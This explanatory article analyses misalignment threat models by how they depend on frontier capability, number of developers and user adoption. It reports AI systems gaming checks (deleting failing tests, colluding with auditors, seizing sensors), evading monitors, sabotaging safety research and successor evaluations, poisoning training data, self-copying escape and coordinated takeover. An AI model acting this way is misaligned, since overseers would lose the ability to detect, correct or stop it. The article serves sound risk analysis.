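# User adoption and proliferation among developers in AI misalignment scenarios

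## Three quantities: the best system, its developers and its users

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developer or user did not intend. In a minor case, a coding assistant might delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, because deleting the test also removes the error message. Safety researchers worry about more serious cases and describe them in scenarios, or threat models. These lay out step by step how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe and what conditions each step requires. Many scenarios include a loss of control, in which people temporarily or permanently cannot direct or stop an AI system.

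Misalignment scenarios differ in how widely AI must have spread for them to happen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that unknowingly uses a scheming system, one that covertly pursues misaligned goals, for its own AI research, where the system gathers access and resources undetected. This scenario requires only one company and no customers. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention the possibility that an AI agent escapes from a fairly inconspicuous business and copies itself. This scenario requires capable AI to have already reached such businesses. A remark that "AI is spreading fast" could support either account or neither, depending on whether the speaker means the ability of the best system, the number of developers who have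 something like it, or the number of people who use AI at all.

### What each quantity measures

Frontier capability is what the most capable system at a single lab can do, whether or not the lab has released it. The usual unit is a test score. Epoch AI, a non-profit group that collects data on AI progress, combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's index value C to the score the model should get, roughly

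expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

where d stands for the difficulty of the benchmark and s for the steepness of the curve. A model with C equal to d should score one half. Epoch estimates all the values together, so that a good result on a hard benchmark reveals more than a good result on an easy one, and it wants at least four results before it gives a model a value. The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the lab Anthropic released in 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In November 2026 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which puts it further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 stood above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

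A public score of this kind is a lower bound on frontier capability, since labs have systems that outsiders cannot test. For example, OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in 2023 (Pistillo 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

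Developer proliferation is growth in the number of organisations that have built, or hold the weights of, systems comparable to the best. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The count depends heavily on what "comparable" means. Two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, made the models that topped the index in November 2026. Epoch AI used a looser test, searching for models that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. By the middle of 2025 it had found 33, made by twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco and the French start-up Mistral. Only two models on that list have an estimate above 10^26 operations: Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Open-weight models complicate the count further, because anyone can download their weights and run or modify them,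 and nobody keeps a register of who has done so.

User adoption is how many firms and people use AI, how often, and for what. Analysts usually express it as a share, and the result depends heavily on what it is a share of. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI. Most of them used it rarely, so the same survey estimated that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old and are included only to show how much the choice of measure matters. More recently, Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that biology researchers now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

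Neither kind of share measures what people use the system for. A clinic where AI drafts appointment letters and one where AI sets drug doses each count as one adopter, but they differ in delegated authority, which is what an AI system may do or decide without a person's approval. Several misalignment scenarios depend on delegated authority more than on the number of users, and researchers cannot measure it by asking firms only whether they use AI.

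### An invented case

Suppose a lab called Northgate has a system that scores 150, no other lab has reached 130, and one firm in five uses AI, always through Northgate's products. A developer counts as comparable if its best system scores within ten points of the leader's.

In March Northgate finishes a system that scores 165 but does not release it. In June two rivals each finish a system that scores 160, and they do not release theirs either. In September an office-software company adds Northgate's old system, which scores 150, to its spreadsheet program, and the share of firms that use AI triples. In December Northgate reaches a score of 180.

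| Month | Best score | Developers within ten points of the best | Firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 150 | 1 | 20% |
| March | 165 | 1 | 20% |
| June | 165 | 3 | 20% |
| September | 165 | 3 | 60% |
| December | 180 | 1 | 60% |

Up to September, each change affects only one of the three columns. Someone watching only the firms would have noticed nothing until September, by which time the best system in the world had not improved for six months.

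In December, the number of comparable developers falls from three to one, although neither rival has become less capable. A count of labs above a fixed score of 155 would still be three. The right count depends on the argument it is used for. If the fear is that a system above some level could break into a power grid, the number of organisations that have passed that level matters, and a leader's further progress does not lower that number. If the fear is that close rivals push the leader to cut corners on safety, their distance from the leader matters. Analysts often state that distance as a lag, the time a developer takes to match a capability the leader has already reached.

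In practice, the three quantities affect one another. Sales to users, for instance, pay for the chips that train the next system. But Stix and colleagues expect that a lab whose best system speeds up its own research may gain more by keeping the system from competitors than by selling it, and that labs may therefore reduce what they offer to the public. The best systems would then keep improving while outsiders used older ones. Stix and colleagues based this prediction on incentives in April 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still releasing their top-scoring models in November 2026. Even so, it is a reason not to infer from public use what the best systems can do.

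### Internal use

Between March and September, Northgate's new system had no outside users, but the lab could have run thousands of copies of it continuously. Internal use is a developer's use of its own systems, often before public release, as with GPT-4, or without any public release.

A lab's use of its own AI needs a separate measure from adoption, even though a lab is a firm and its staff are users. A survey of businesses counts Northgate as one firm that uses AI, whether its staff ask a chatbot a few questions a week or ten thousand agents write its software. Internal use could instead be measured by the number of copies running or the amount of computation they consume. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives an example from October 2026, when OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices that outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That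 growth would not change the share of firms that use AI.

Labs also let systems do things internally that they don't allow outside. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that labs often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because they were not trained to refuse harmful ones. Internal systems can also get permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as reading the lab's private code, writing to experimental code and launching training runs. In some arrangements, one system calls on others with little human supervision. Delegated authority can therefore be high inside a lab even though the number of users is tiny.

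Outside use also produces evidence that inside use does not, because customers complain, academics run tests, journalists write stories and competitors examine the system. Kwon and Casper observe that nothing comparable reaches regulators from inside a lab unless the lab chooses to disclose it. The absence of public trouble is therefore weak evidence about what happens in-house. Kwon and Casper add that internal use affects public products, because a lab that uses its best systems for AI research is also deciding how fast the next public system arrives.

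The boundary is blurry in places. Some of the definitions Pistillo collects allow the company to give a few outside experts access, and a lab that shares an unreleased model with a dozen partner firms is somewhere between internal use and adoption.

### Diffusion, proliferation, deployment

Three words common in this debate are used for more than one of these quantities, "diffusion" most of all. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", distinguish four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, sometimes with changes to the structure of firms or to the law. Diffusion in this sense describes user adoption,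 and Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of slow economic change on diffusion being slow. None of the four stages measures the number of developers. Internal use has no obvious place among the stages either, since a lab can use a new model on its own code without a product or a customer.

People who trace how language models pass from one lab to another use the word differently. For them, diffusion happens when someone acquires something that another party already has, such as a trained model, its training code, a dataset or an algorithm. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 without releasing the weights. Other organisations that wanted such a model had to train their own until May 2022, when Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a model of similar size. This kind of diffusion raises the number of developers but may add no users. Millions of people can also use a chatbot on a website,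 which Narayanan and Kapoor count as diffusion, without any of them acquiring the model.

In January 2025, the US government used "diffusion" in yet another way. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export-control rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was meant to regulate the "global diffusion" of the most advanced models and of large clusters of advanced chips. It limited the total computing power that could go to particular countries and placed new controls on the weights of certain closed models. Diffusion here means the movement of hardware and files across borders. Chips in a foreign data centre can train a rival to the best system, which bears on developer proliferation, or answer customers' questions, which bears on adoption, and export limits apply to both uses. BIS later announced that it would rescind the rule and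 told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

Even a single document can use "diffusion" in more than one sense. In its review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI (2026) wrote of a "diffusion of capabilities" when Chinese open-weight models closed in on American ones released only months before. Later in the review, it proposed a study of "AI diffusion and adoption" that would use polls and surveys to find out who uses AI, where and for what. A reader who confused the two senses would take the fact that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had nearly caught up with OpenAI as evidence that firms were adopting AI quickly.

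"Proliferation" is also ambiguous. Most readers know the word from nuclear weapons, where it means that more states have the bomb. BIS used it in a similar sense when it warned, in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), of the "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest clusters. But when Narayanan and Kapoor write that applications of predictive software have proliferated, such as tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, they mean that there are more uses and more users. Safety researchers also apply the word to an AI that copies itself onto other machines. In that case the number of running copies grows, even if the numbers of developers and willing users do not, possibly with nobody in charge of the new copies. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss this possibility as a misalignment risk, but they don't call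 it proliferation.

Sources disagree over whether an AI system counts as deployed before it is released outside the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues say that it does, and define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to that organisation. They follow the *International AI Safety Report*, a 2025 expert survey that lists internal and external forms of deployment side by side. They also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that most allowed a reading of "deploy" wider than public or commercial release.

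Laws differ in how they treat a developer's internal use of its models. In California's *SB 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the largest models, to deploy a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The law covers internal use separately, requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks that arise from it and send summaries to the state's emergency office, by default every three months. For a model that never leaves the lab, a developer must therefore submit confidential summaries but need not publish the report required on deployment. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use but exempts those that serve only scientific research and development, and a model that helps to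 build its successor could fall into either category. Kwon and Casper conclude that enforcement of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill then before the US Congress, would begin only with external release.

An argument about AI risk can depend on what "deployment" means. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment and much less from development, but they don't include deployment among the four terms they define. If the word covers a lab's use of its own systems, their claim is compatible with a catastrophe that begins inside the lab before the public has heard of the system. If it covers only use by others, their claim implies that such scenarios are not a main source of risk, and the slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks does not show that this is true.

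## What each scenario assumes about labs, developers and users

"Deployment" has one further meaning, which is useful for comparing scenarios. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it as the point where an AI system leaves development and testing for "a position of real-world influence", even if it acts only through people who follow its instructions. This definition doesn't depend on the number of users, so a system that advises one head of government counts as deployed just as a chatbot with a million users does.

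For simplicity, Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment, like a product launch. He adds that it is sometimes gradual, with delegated authority growing through separate decisions that each give a system a little more influence. A research agent that never leaves the lab is a borderline case, because if it chooses the training data for the next model, it influences something that millions of people may later use. Carlsmith calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence without anyone choosing to release it.

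Misalignment scenarios differ in how a system reaches a position of influence and in what it needs once it gets there.

### A single lab

The best-known scenario, described in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, begins in a world much like today's. A lab trains a system that can plan and act on its own. The system very quickly becomes far better than people at every kind of mental work, perhaps because each improvement it makes to itself helps it make the next. The lab then releases it, it talks someone into releasing it, or it escapes. Starting from almost nothing, it defeats everyone who tries to stop it.

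Every step in this scenario depends on frontier capability. Other developers matter only before the takeover, when racing against them might lead the lab to skimp on safety. User adoption plays no role, because the takeover ends before a market could form. The system's goals may be wrong because the lab trained it towards a bad target, such as maximum production (outer misalignment), or because training produced a goal other than the one it rewarded (inner misalignment). The assumptions about labs, developers and users are the same in both cases.

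Writers often call AI's rise to a dangerous level of capability a "take-off". Carlsmith separates five ideas that people tend to combine under that word. A take-off can be fast, break with past trends, leave one actor far ahead of the rest, be driven by AI's own contributions to AI research, or come from a single system that improves itself. Speed describes frontier capability rather than the gap between developers, so several labs could stay level with one another during a fast take-off. The *Superintelligence* story usually combines all five, but Carlsmith argues that serious risk can arise without any of them.

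A newer one-lab scenario, from Stix and colleagues, starts with an ordinary business decision rather than a sudden leap. A lab gives an advanced system the broad mission of improving AI research. The system does well at first, for instance by cutting training costs to a third, and the lab rewards it with harder tasks, more computing power and more freedom. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who try to change its objective, which slow the research down. Whenever it works around a rule and gets good results, those results reinforce the workaround. Eventually it may hide copies of itself, take administrator rights over data centres, alter the monitoring software or sabotage safety research that could expose it.

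Stix and colleagues illustrate how fast this could go with a hypothetical calculation. They start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, meaning that a model trained with a third of the computation can match last year's result. Suppose AI researchers raise the yearly factor from 3 to 9. A ninefold improvement is two successive threefold improvements, so the lab makes a year's progress in six months. Tripling the yearly factor therefore only doubles the speed. A lab that worked three times as fast would reach a yearly factor of 27 and make a year's progress in four months. The calculation covers only algorithms and assumes that the lab has enough chips to test its ideas at the higher pace.

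Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, describe how misalignment could pass from one generation of systems to the next:

1. A lab hands part of its research to AI agents. At least one is misaligned, and the lab's tests do not reveal it.
2. The agent influences the training of the next model. It might poison the training data, corrupt the model that scores answers during training, or slow down research on alignment. The new model comes out misaligned or with a hidden backdoor.
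3. The agent also sabotages the tests of the new model, so the lab doesn't notice.
4. The lab gives the new model the old one's research job, with too few safeguards.
5. The new model, which is more capable, does the same to its own successor.

Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". It requires capable systems, heavy internal use and substantial delegated authority, but not customers or an intelligence explosion. They do expect that an intelligence explosion would make the danger much worse.

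In this account, human oversight could weaken as the cycle continues. People see only the small part of the agents' work that AI reviewers pass on. They can't keep up with the volume, so they either approve work they haven't properly checked or hand the checking to more AI agents. As agents move from carrying out experiments to choosing them, people may lose track of which goals the research serves. So far, labs have handed over more of the execution of research than of the decisions, and people still set the overall direction and make the most consequential approvals.

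The argument is weakest at step 2. Pistillo and colleagues assume that nobody has found a reliable way to train a model to pursue the goals its developers choose. A misaligned agent would face the same problem in giving its own goals to its successor. The cycle doesn't require that precision, since spoiling safety training is probably easier than instilling a particular goal, and a successor that is misaligned in some other way can still do harm. But that successor would have no special reason to cooperate with its predecessor, so misalignment might not build steadily in one direction. Pistillo and colleagues label their diagram of the cycle illustrative. They have better evidence for step 1, since standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

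In this scenario, competition from other developers pushes a lab to remove human checks. Pistillo and colleagues invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up only some steps of a process. If people keep a share h of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly, the whole process speeds up by at most 1/h. A lab whose staff keep 10% of the work can go ten times as fast as before, and one whose staff keep 1% can go a hundred times as fast. The last human checks therefore slow a lab the most. A lab without rivals could accept the delay, but a lab that expects an early lead to become permanent has a strong reason to drop the checks. Formal models of racing examine how this pressure changes with the number of competitors.

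### Systems in wide use

*What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, contains two stories set after AI has spread through the economy. Christiano thought failure would probably not take the form of a sudden takeover by one malicious system.

The first scenario, "You get what you measure", concerns the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people care about. Machine learning is good at pursuing the measurable goals because it can try huge numbers of strategies and keep whatever raises the score. It can lower the number of reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime, and raise customers' stated satisfaction more easily than improve their lives. Companies, police forces and legislatures adopt such systems because they work. For a while, people notice when a measure no longer serves its purpose and fix it. As the systems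 grow more complex, the fixes require AI that also pursues some measurable target, and eventually the combined effect of millions of systems works against large attempts at reform. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

This scenario depends on adoption from the moment institutions start to rely on AI systems. It also requires substantial capability, since AI must outcompete human reasoning in most areas, but no system ever has to seize power. The number of developers hardly matters to the mechanism, since one company could supply every police force and every bank. The competition that drives the scenario is among users, because a state that slows adoption falls behind economically and militarily, regardless of who built its rivals' software.

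Christiano later described a harsher version, in which the systems aim to make the world look good to human judges. In one example, a factory's AI colludes with the AI that audits it to report excellent quarterly results without any real revenue. People respond by adding sensors and adjusting the training, which works for a time. Eventually the systems find it easier to take control of the sensors than to get good readings honestly, and they disempower or kill anyone who could interfere. This version requires the same wide adoption, and systems able to win a physical struggle.

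The second story in *What failure looks like* concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training favors systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence for its own purposes will perform well because that is how it gets used. At first, such systems are useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money or a law-enforcement system resists being switched off. If people deal with these failures efficiently, they may never get a larger warning. Society comes to depend on the systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and the systems stop cooperating because they now gain more by taking control.

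Adoption becomes essential at the point where recovery is no longer possible. Before that, capability matters most, because the systems must outwit whoever monitors them. A larger number of developers could raise or lower the risk. Christiano's catastrophe requires many systems to fail together, which seems more likely if they all come from two or three labs with similar training methods. More developers could mean more variety and less chance of a joint failure, but not if they copied one another's methods or built on the same open-weight model.

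Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers, explained why the failures must be simultaneous. He described a world in which AI designs and runs factories, writes most code, makes most trades and would fight any war. One badly behaved system is not generally a problem, because other systems would oppose it or alert people. Each system therefore behaves well as long as it expects the others to, but joining a revolt becomes the better strategy once it expects the others to join. Christiano compared this to a human coup, where each officer's choice depends on what the rest will do. A hot war could make a revolt more likely because people would find it harder to notice and correct problems.

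Christiano put his confidence in these outcomes at "tens of percent" and said that removing almost any single step would still leave some of the risk. Wide adoption is a feature of the catastrophe he considers most likely, though he said that one system scheming against a human world remains possible. He also thought that if every system trained with deep learning had turned on people at once in early 2023, humanity would probably have been all right. He would presumably be less sure of this in a more automated economy, since he argues that the danger grows as people hand more over to AI.

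Fifteen months earlier, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano had put the point of no return at mass delegation. He argued that once people have assigned their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they can't reverse the change, because nearly everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI that opposes the reversal. Here the point of no return depends on how much work AI does and the authority that goes with it.

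*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human labour and thought to function. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and that reason would be much weaker if its revenue came from taxes on AI profits.

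The process starts when firms replace workers, and then managers, because AI is cheaper, faster and easier to copy. People also invest less in training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes replacing them more attractive. Companies that have automated use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion in favour of further automation. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but lose their say over the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

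Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for whole institutions as well as for AI systems, and their scenario doesn't fit neatly into the usual meaning of misalignment. The result could be disastrous even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked. They conclude that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

This scenario requires firms to replace workers with AI, rather than only use it to help them. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of American output paid to workers has stayed around 60% for more than a century. If every firm used AI to help its staff and that share remained at 60%, user adoption would be complete but the scenario's central mechanism would not have started. The labour share would therefore be a much better measure of replacement than the number of firms with an AI subscription. *Dimensional Characterization and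 Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a similar path as a flowchart, from capability to widespread use, then to job losses and finally to people who can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. Restrictions on one lab would do little about these later steps.

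A scenario that involves the whole of society gives people many chances to object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects political movements, conflict and uneven adoption across countries, any of which could slow, split or reverse the process. He also expects people to react to what they believe is coming, so the largest disruptions might arrive before the most advanced AI.

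Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They argue that resistance in one area is hard to sustain because pressure returns through another. Voters might use the state to protect jobs while automated companies use their profits to change what the state does. Who is right depends on how much a country or firm loses by declining to automate. Opposition can last for decades if the loss is small, but the holdouts shrink or give in if they lose heavily within a few years. Neither side measures that loss. Jedlička relies on historical parallels that he calls mainly heuristic, and Kulveit and colleagues rely on an argument about incentives. Jedlička's objection is much weaker against the one-lab scenarios, where the public cannot refuse something it has not seen.

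### Many competing systems

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, contains a set of stories in which no single person or system causes the disaster. In the best-known story, the "Production Web", researchers publish a new algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing technology companies turn it into software that advises managers, and managers soon find that it can do most of their job. Companies that do not automate their decisions fall behind, so nearly all companies automate them.

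The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing, and together they can operate without any outside company. Within a few years software and robots replace almost all their workers, who leave with generous payments. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Customers get cheap goods, so it is hard to argue in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing production at humanity's expense, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

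Critch then changes the details. In one variation, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, governments demand detailed reports, and some countries relax their rules to attract the booming companies until stricter countries follow. Both variations end the same way, and Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. He argues that aligning or shutting down one system or company may not be enough to stop the Production Web, because competitive pressure would replace it with another.

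The Production Web story requires adoption, and it includes several developers. But the competitive pressure comes from the companies that use the software, and it would remain if a single vendor sold to all of them. A single vendor could, however, withdraw the product or change it for everyone at once, which nobody can do when there are many vendors and the algorithm is published. Developer proliferation therefore makes the Production Web harder to stop but doesn't drive it. The same is true of the "You get what you measure" story and of gradual disempowerment.

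Critch's faster story, usually known as the "flash economy", depends much more directly on proliferation. On day 1, a fictional company called CoinMart releases open-source software that negotiates in ordinary language. Developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are businesses that run on software and make deals in a digital currency. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can predict human institutions very reliably and run their own AI research. Some DAOs set up anonymous news sites and publish true information that weakens particular companies, making those companies more willing to deal with the DAOs. By day 150, the DAOs have business arrangements with almost every major company. They keep people happy by giving away houses and food, and by the second year they are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

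This scenario depends on CoinMart publishing its software, since otherwise one group would hold the technology, much as in the single-lab scenario. Adoption goes from close to zero on day 1 to near-universal five months later. The DAOs cause this themselves by offering companies deals worth taking. The scenario requires a much larger jump in ability than the Production Web does, and it gives regulators months instead of years to respond.

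The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has described another scenario, which combines wide use with a single winner. Many misaligned systems work in the economy, and each has reason to behave while others can restrain it. Then one project buys more computing power, improves its system faster than its rivals do, and pulls far enough ahead to defeat everyone. Developer proliferation is a safeguard in this scenario, because a rival that stays close prevents the decisive lead.

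### How adoption can stand in for capability

Scenarios in which AI advances quickly require an extremely capable system, because it must overcome the world starting with no power or resources. They require little from society beyond a decision to build the system and a failure to contain it. In slower scenarios, a misaligned system already runs factories, holds money or controls drones when the conflict begins, so it can win with far less ability. In "You get what you measure", the system doesn't need the ability to seize power, because people hand power over bit by bit.

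Slow stories make a weaker assumption about machines but a stronger one about people. They include years in which systems misbehave, people see at least some of it, and firms and governments keep using them. There must be some reason for this continued use. Profits and military advantages may come early, while the harm comes later and falls on others. Owners who have grown rich from AI can lobby against restrictions. The evidence may also be ambiguous, because most things that people measure are improving. The more visible the damage, the stronger the pressures to keep using AI have to be. "You get what you measure" contains few obvious disasters, so moderate pressure is enough, but the Production Web unfolds in plain sight and requires a great deal of pressure.

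User adoption and frontier capability can therefore partly replace each other. The table marks how each scenario uses the three quantities.

| Scenario | Frontier capability | Developer proliferation | User adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system becomes superintelligent | Needed, far above human level | Makes it easier, through haste before release | Irrelevant |
| Misaligned systems do a lab's research | Needed, enough to run AI research | Makes it easier, through pressure to automate | Makes it easier, at the last step |
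| You get what you measure | Needed, but no ability to seize power | Makes it easier, since no one can withdraw the product | Needed |
| Influence-seeking systems | Needed, enough to fool monitors | Makes it harder if designs differ | Needed |
| Gradual disempowerment | Needed, enough to replace most workers | Makes it easier, since no one can withdraw the product | Needed, as replacement of people |
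| Production Web | Needed, enough to run companies | Makes it easier, since no one can withdraw the product | Needed |
| Flash economy | Needed, after a sudden jump | Needed, through open release | Needed, but only after release |
| One project pulls ahead | Needed, well above rivals | Makes it harder | Makes it easier |

Every row is marked "needed" in the capability column, but the one-lab scenarios require capability in the lab's best system, released or not, while the scenarios that require wide use need it in the systems that firms run. An unreleased model, however capable, contributes nothing to gradual disempowerment until someone uses it, or a product it helped to build, outside the lab.

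Adoption and capability can substitute for each other only to a limited extent. A misaligned system benefits from the authority it holds, which is only loosely related to how many people use AI. Critch also describes a "flash war" in which two countries each connect an automatic retaliation system to their weapons, and one malfunction kills everyone. That scenario needs only two users, while a billion people asking a chatbot for recipes would give a misaligned system much less authority.

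Wide use of AI can also strengthen defences against misaligned systems. Christiano expects AI to do most of the monitoring in a heavily automated world, and Carlsmith expects better tools for detecting and containing bad behaviour than existed when he wrote. If some of those systems are reliably aligned, greater adoption helps the defenders as well as the misaligned systems. Systems in different jobs would also have different goals, so an AI that edits a newspaper would have reason to expose a factory AI that poisons a river. This is a fair objection to any scenario in which thousands of systems turn on people together. It is strongest early on, while people still control the courts and the press. Later, the two AIs might settle the matter between themselves without involving people.

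Slow adoption also lets people learn from mistakes. Carlsmith calls early, containable misbehaviour a "warning shot" and thinks it would help, but gives reasons not to rely on it. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, or may train a system out of only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will make fewer detectable attempts at misbehaviour, which could look like progress in alignment. Some actors will continue anyway, and their gains will put pressure on more careful ones.

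Perhaps the main uncertainty in the slow scenarios is how hard firms and governments would press on with AI after warnings, and the usual historical comparisons suggest opposite answers. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several could have gained by it. Emissions, however, kept growing after scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about global warming in the 1980s. Restraint was easier with nuclear weapons because the damage would be immediate, obvious and likely to fall on the attacker too, whereas the harm from emissions comes later than the benefits and falls mostly on others. AI failures like the one in Critch's flash war would resemble the nuclear case, but gradual disempowerment looks much more like emissions, since each firm gains by automating and none bears all of the harm.

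### Setting outside users to zero

The effect of adoption is easiest to see in a case where no outside firm or member of the public uses AI, but labs have the same systems and still use them internally.

If only the lab used its AI systems, training could still produce influence-seeking ones, because that depends only on what the lab rewards. These systems could still look harmless, but they would not be running companies or doing police work. If they all failed during a war, the lab would lose its AI research staff, but the rest of the world would lose nothing it relied on. People could switch off the data centre, so the scenario would not reach the point where recovery becomes impossible.

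Christiano writes that *What failure looks like* assumes "reasonably broad deployment", which becomes less likely the faster AI advances. With a fast enough take-off, he expects essentially the same problems to occur inside a lab instead of across the world. The influence-seeking system would then earn the trust of the lab's managers and gain authority over training runs and safety tests. Pistillo and colleagues describe almost the same scenario. The same mechanism operates inside the lab, but the catastrophe then requires a much more capable system or some way out of the lab.

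The misalignment cycle runs the same way without outside users. The lab still has staff, training data, tests and successor systems, so each generation can corrupt the next. The absence of outside users matters only at the end, when the latest system has to affect people who have never used it.

Critics of the one-lab story concentrate on that last step. A system with no role outside the lab has no customers to mislead, no factories and no legal standing, and it has never handled a government's affairs. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, stresses the large gap between seeking power and getting it. A system that outperforms the best individual experts may still lose to large organisations with good technology. To become more capable, it may need chips, data and physical experiments. It must also hide from people who are looking for it, which is difficult if it needs a factory. An intuition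 from economics also suggests that a project that has to defeat everyone else needs a large share of the world's resources, or a sudden lead big enough to compensate.

A system could gain reach without users by escaping. Carlsmith mentions an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers and would be very hard to remove. This reach is limited, though, because only a small fraction of existing computers could run a frontier model, and an escaped copy would probably struggle to obtain the chips to train a better version of itself. Escape helps the system most if it can already do great harm.

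Another reply is that people who began with no money, office or army have gained control of large countries within a couple of decades, mainly by persuading others. A very persuasive system might do the same faster. But those people succeeded by recruiting followers and taking over institutions, so they still needed reach, even though they started with little.

The most convincing reply is that an agent that has corrupted the tests can wait for the lab to approve its successor and sell it. Pistillo and colleagues include this possibility and add that an agent with authority over release decisions could approve a dangerous model itself. Neither route requires superhuman hacking or an escape from the lab. Both routes do require outside users, and the harm then depends on what customers let the new model do.

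The response also depends on how many other developers have comparable systems. If rivals have kept pace and their systems are sound, they can test the released model, find its flaws and help contain it. If the lab is a year ahead, nobody outside may be able to recognise what it has released. Carlsmith warns, though, that a single dominant system is not the only danger. People could lose control to many misaligned systems that compete with one another, much as chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans, who have no single government. Rivals provide protection only if they have not made the same mistakes in training, and the number of developers does not show whether they have.

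## Formal models of how the number of developers changes the risk

Rival developers can catch each other's mistakes or make the same ones, and simple probability shows how much that difference matters. Suppose that each of n developers has a probability p of losing control of a dangerous system in a given year, and that one developer's failure makes another's no more likely. A single developer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

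1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, the total risk is 5.9% with three developers and 21.5% with twelve. The 2% and the other inputs in this example are invented.

Now suppose that half the time the developers' outcomes are linked, so that either all of them fail or none do, perhaps because they all rely on the same training method or the same faulty safety test. The chance that at least one of twelve developers fails in a year is then half of 2% plus half of 21.5%, or 11.8%. If their outcomes were always linked, the chance would be 2% for any number of developers. Shared causes make it less likely that any developer fails but much more likely that all of them do. The chance that all twelve fail in the same year is practically zero if their outcomes are independent and 1% if they are linked half the time. Christiano's scenario, in which many systems turn on people at once, depends on this chance of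 joint failure.
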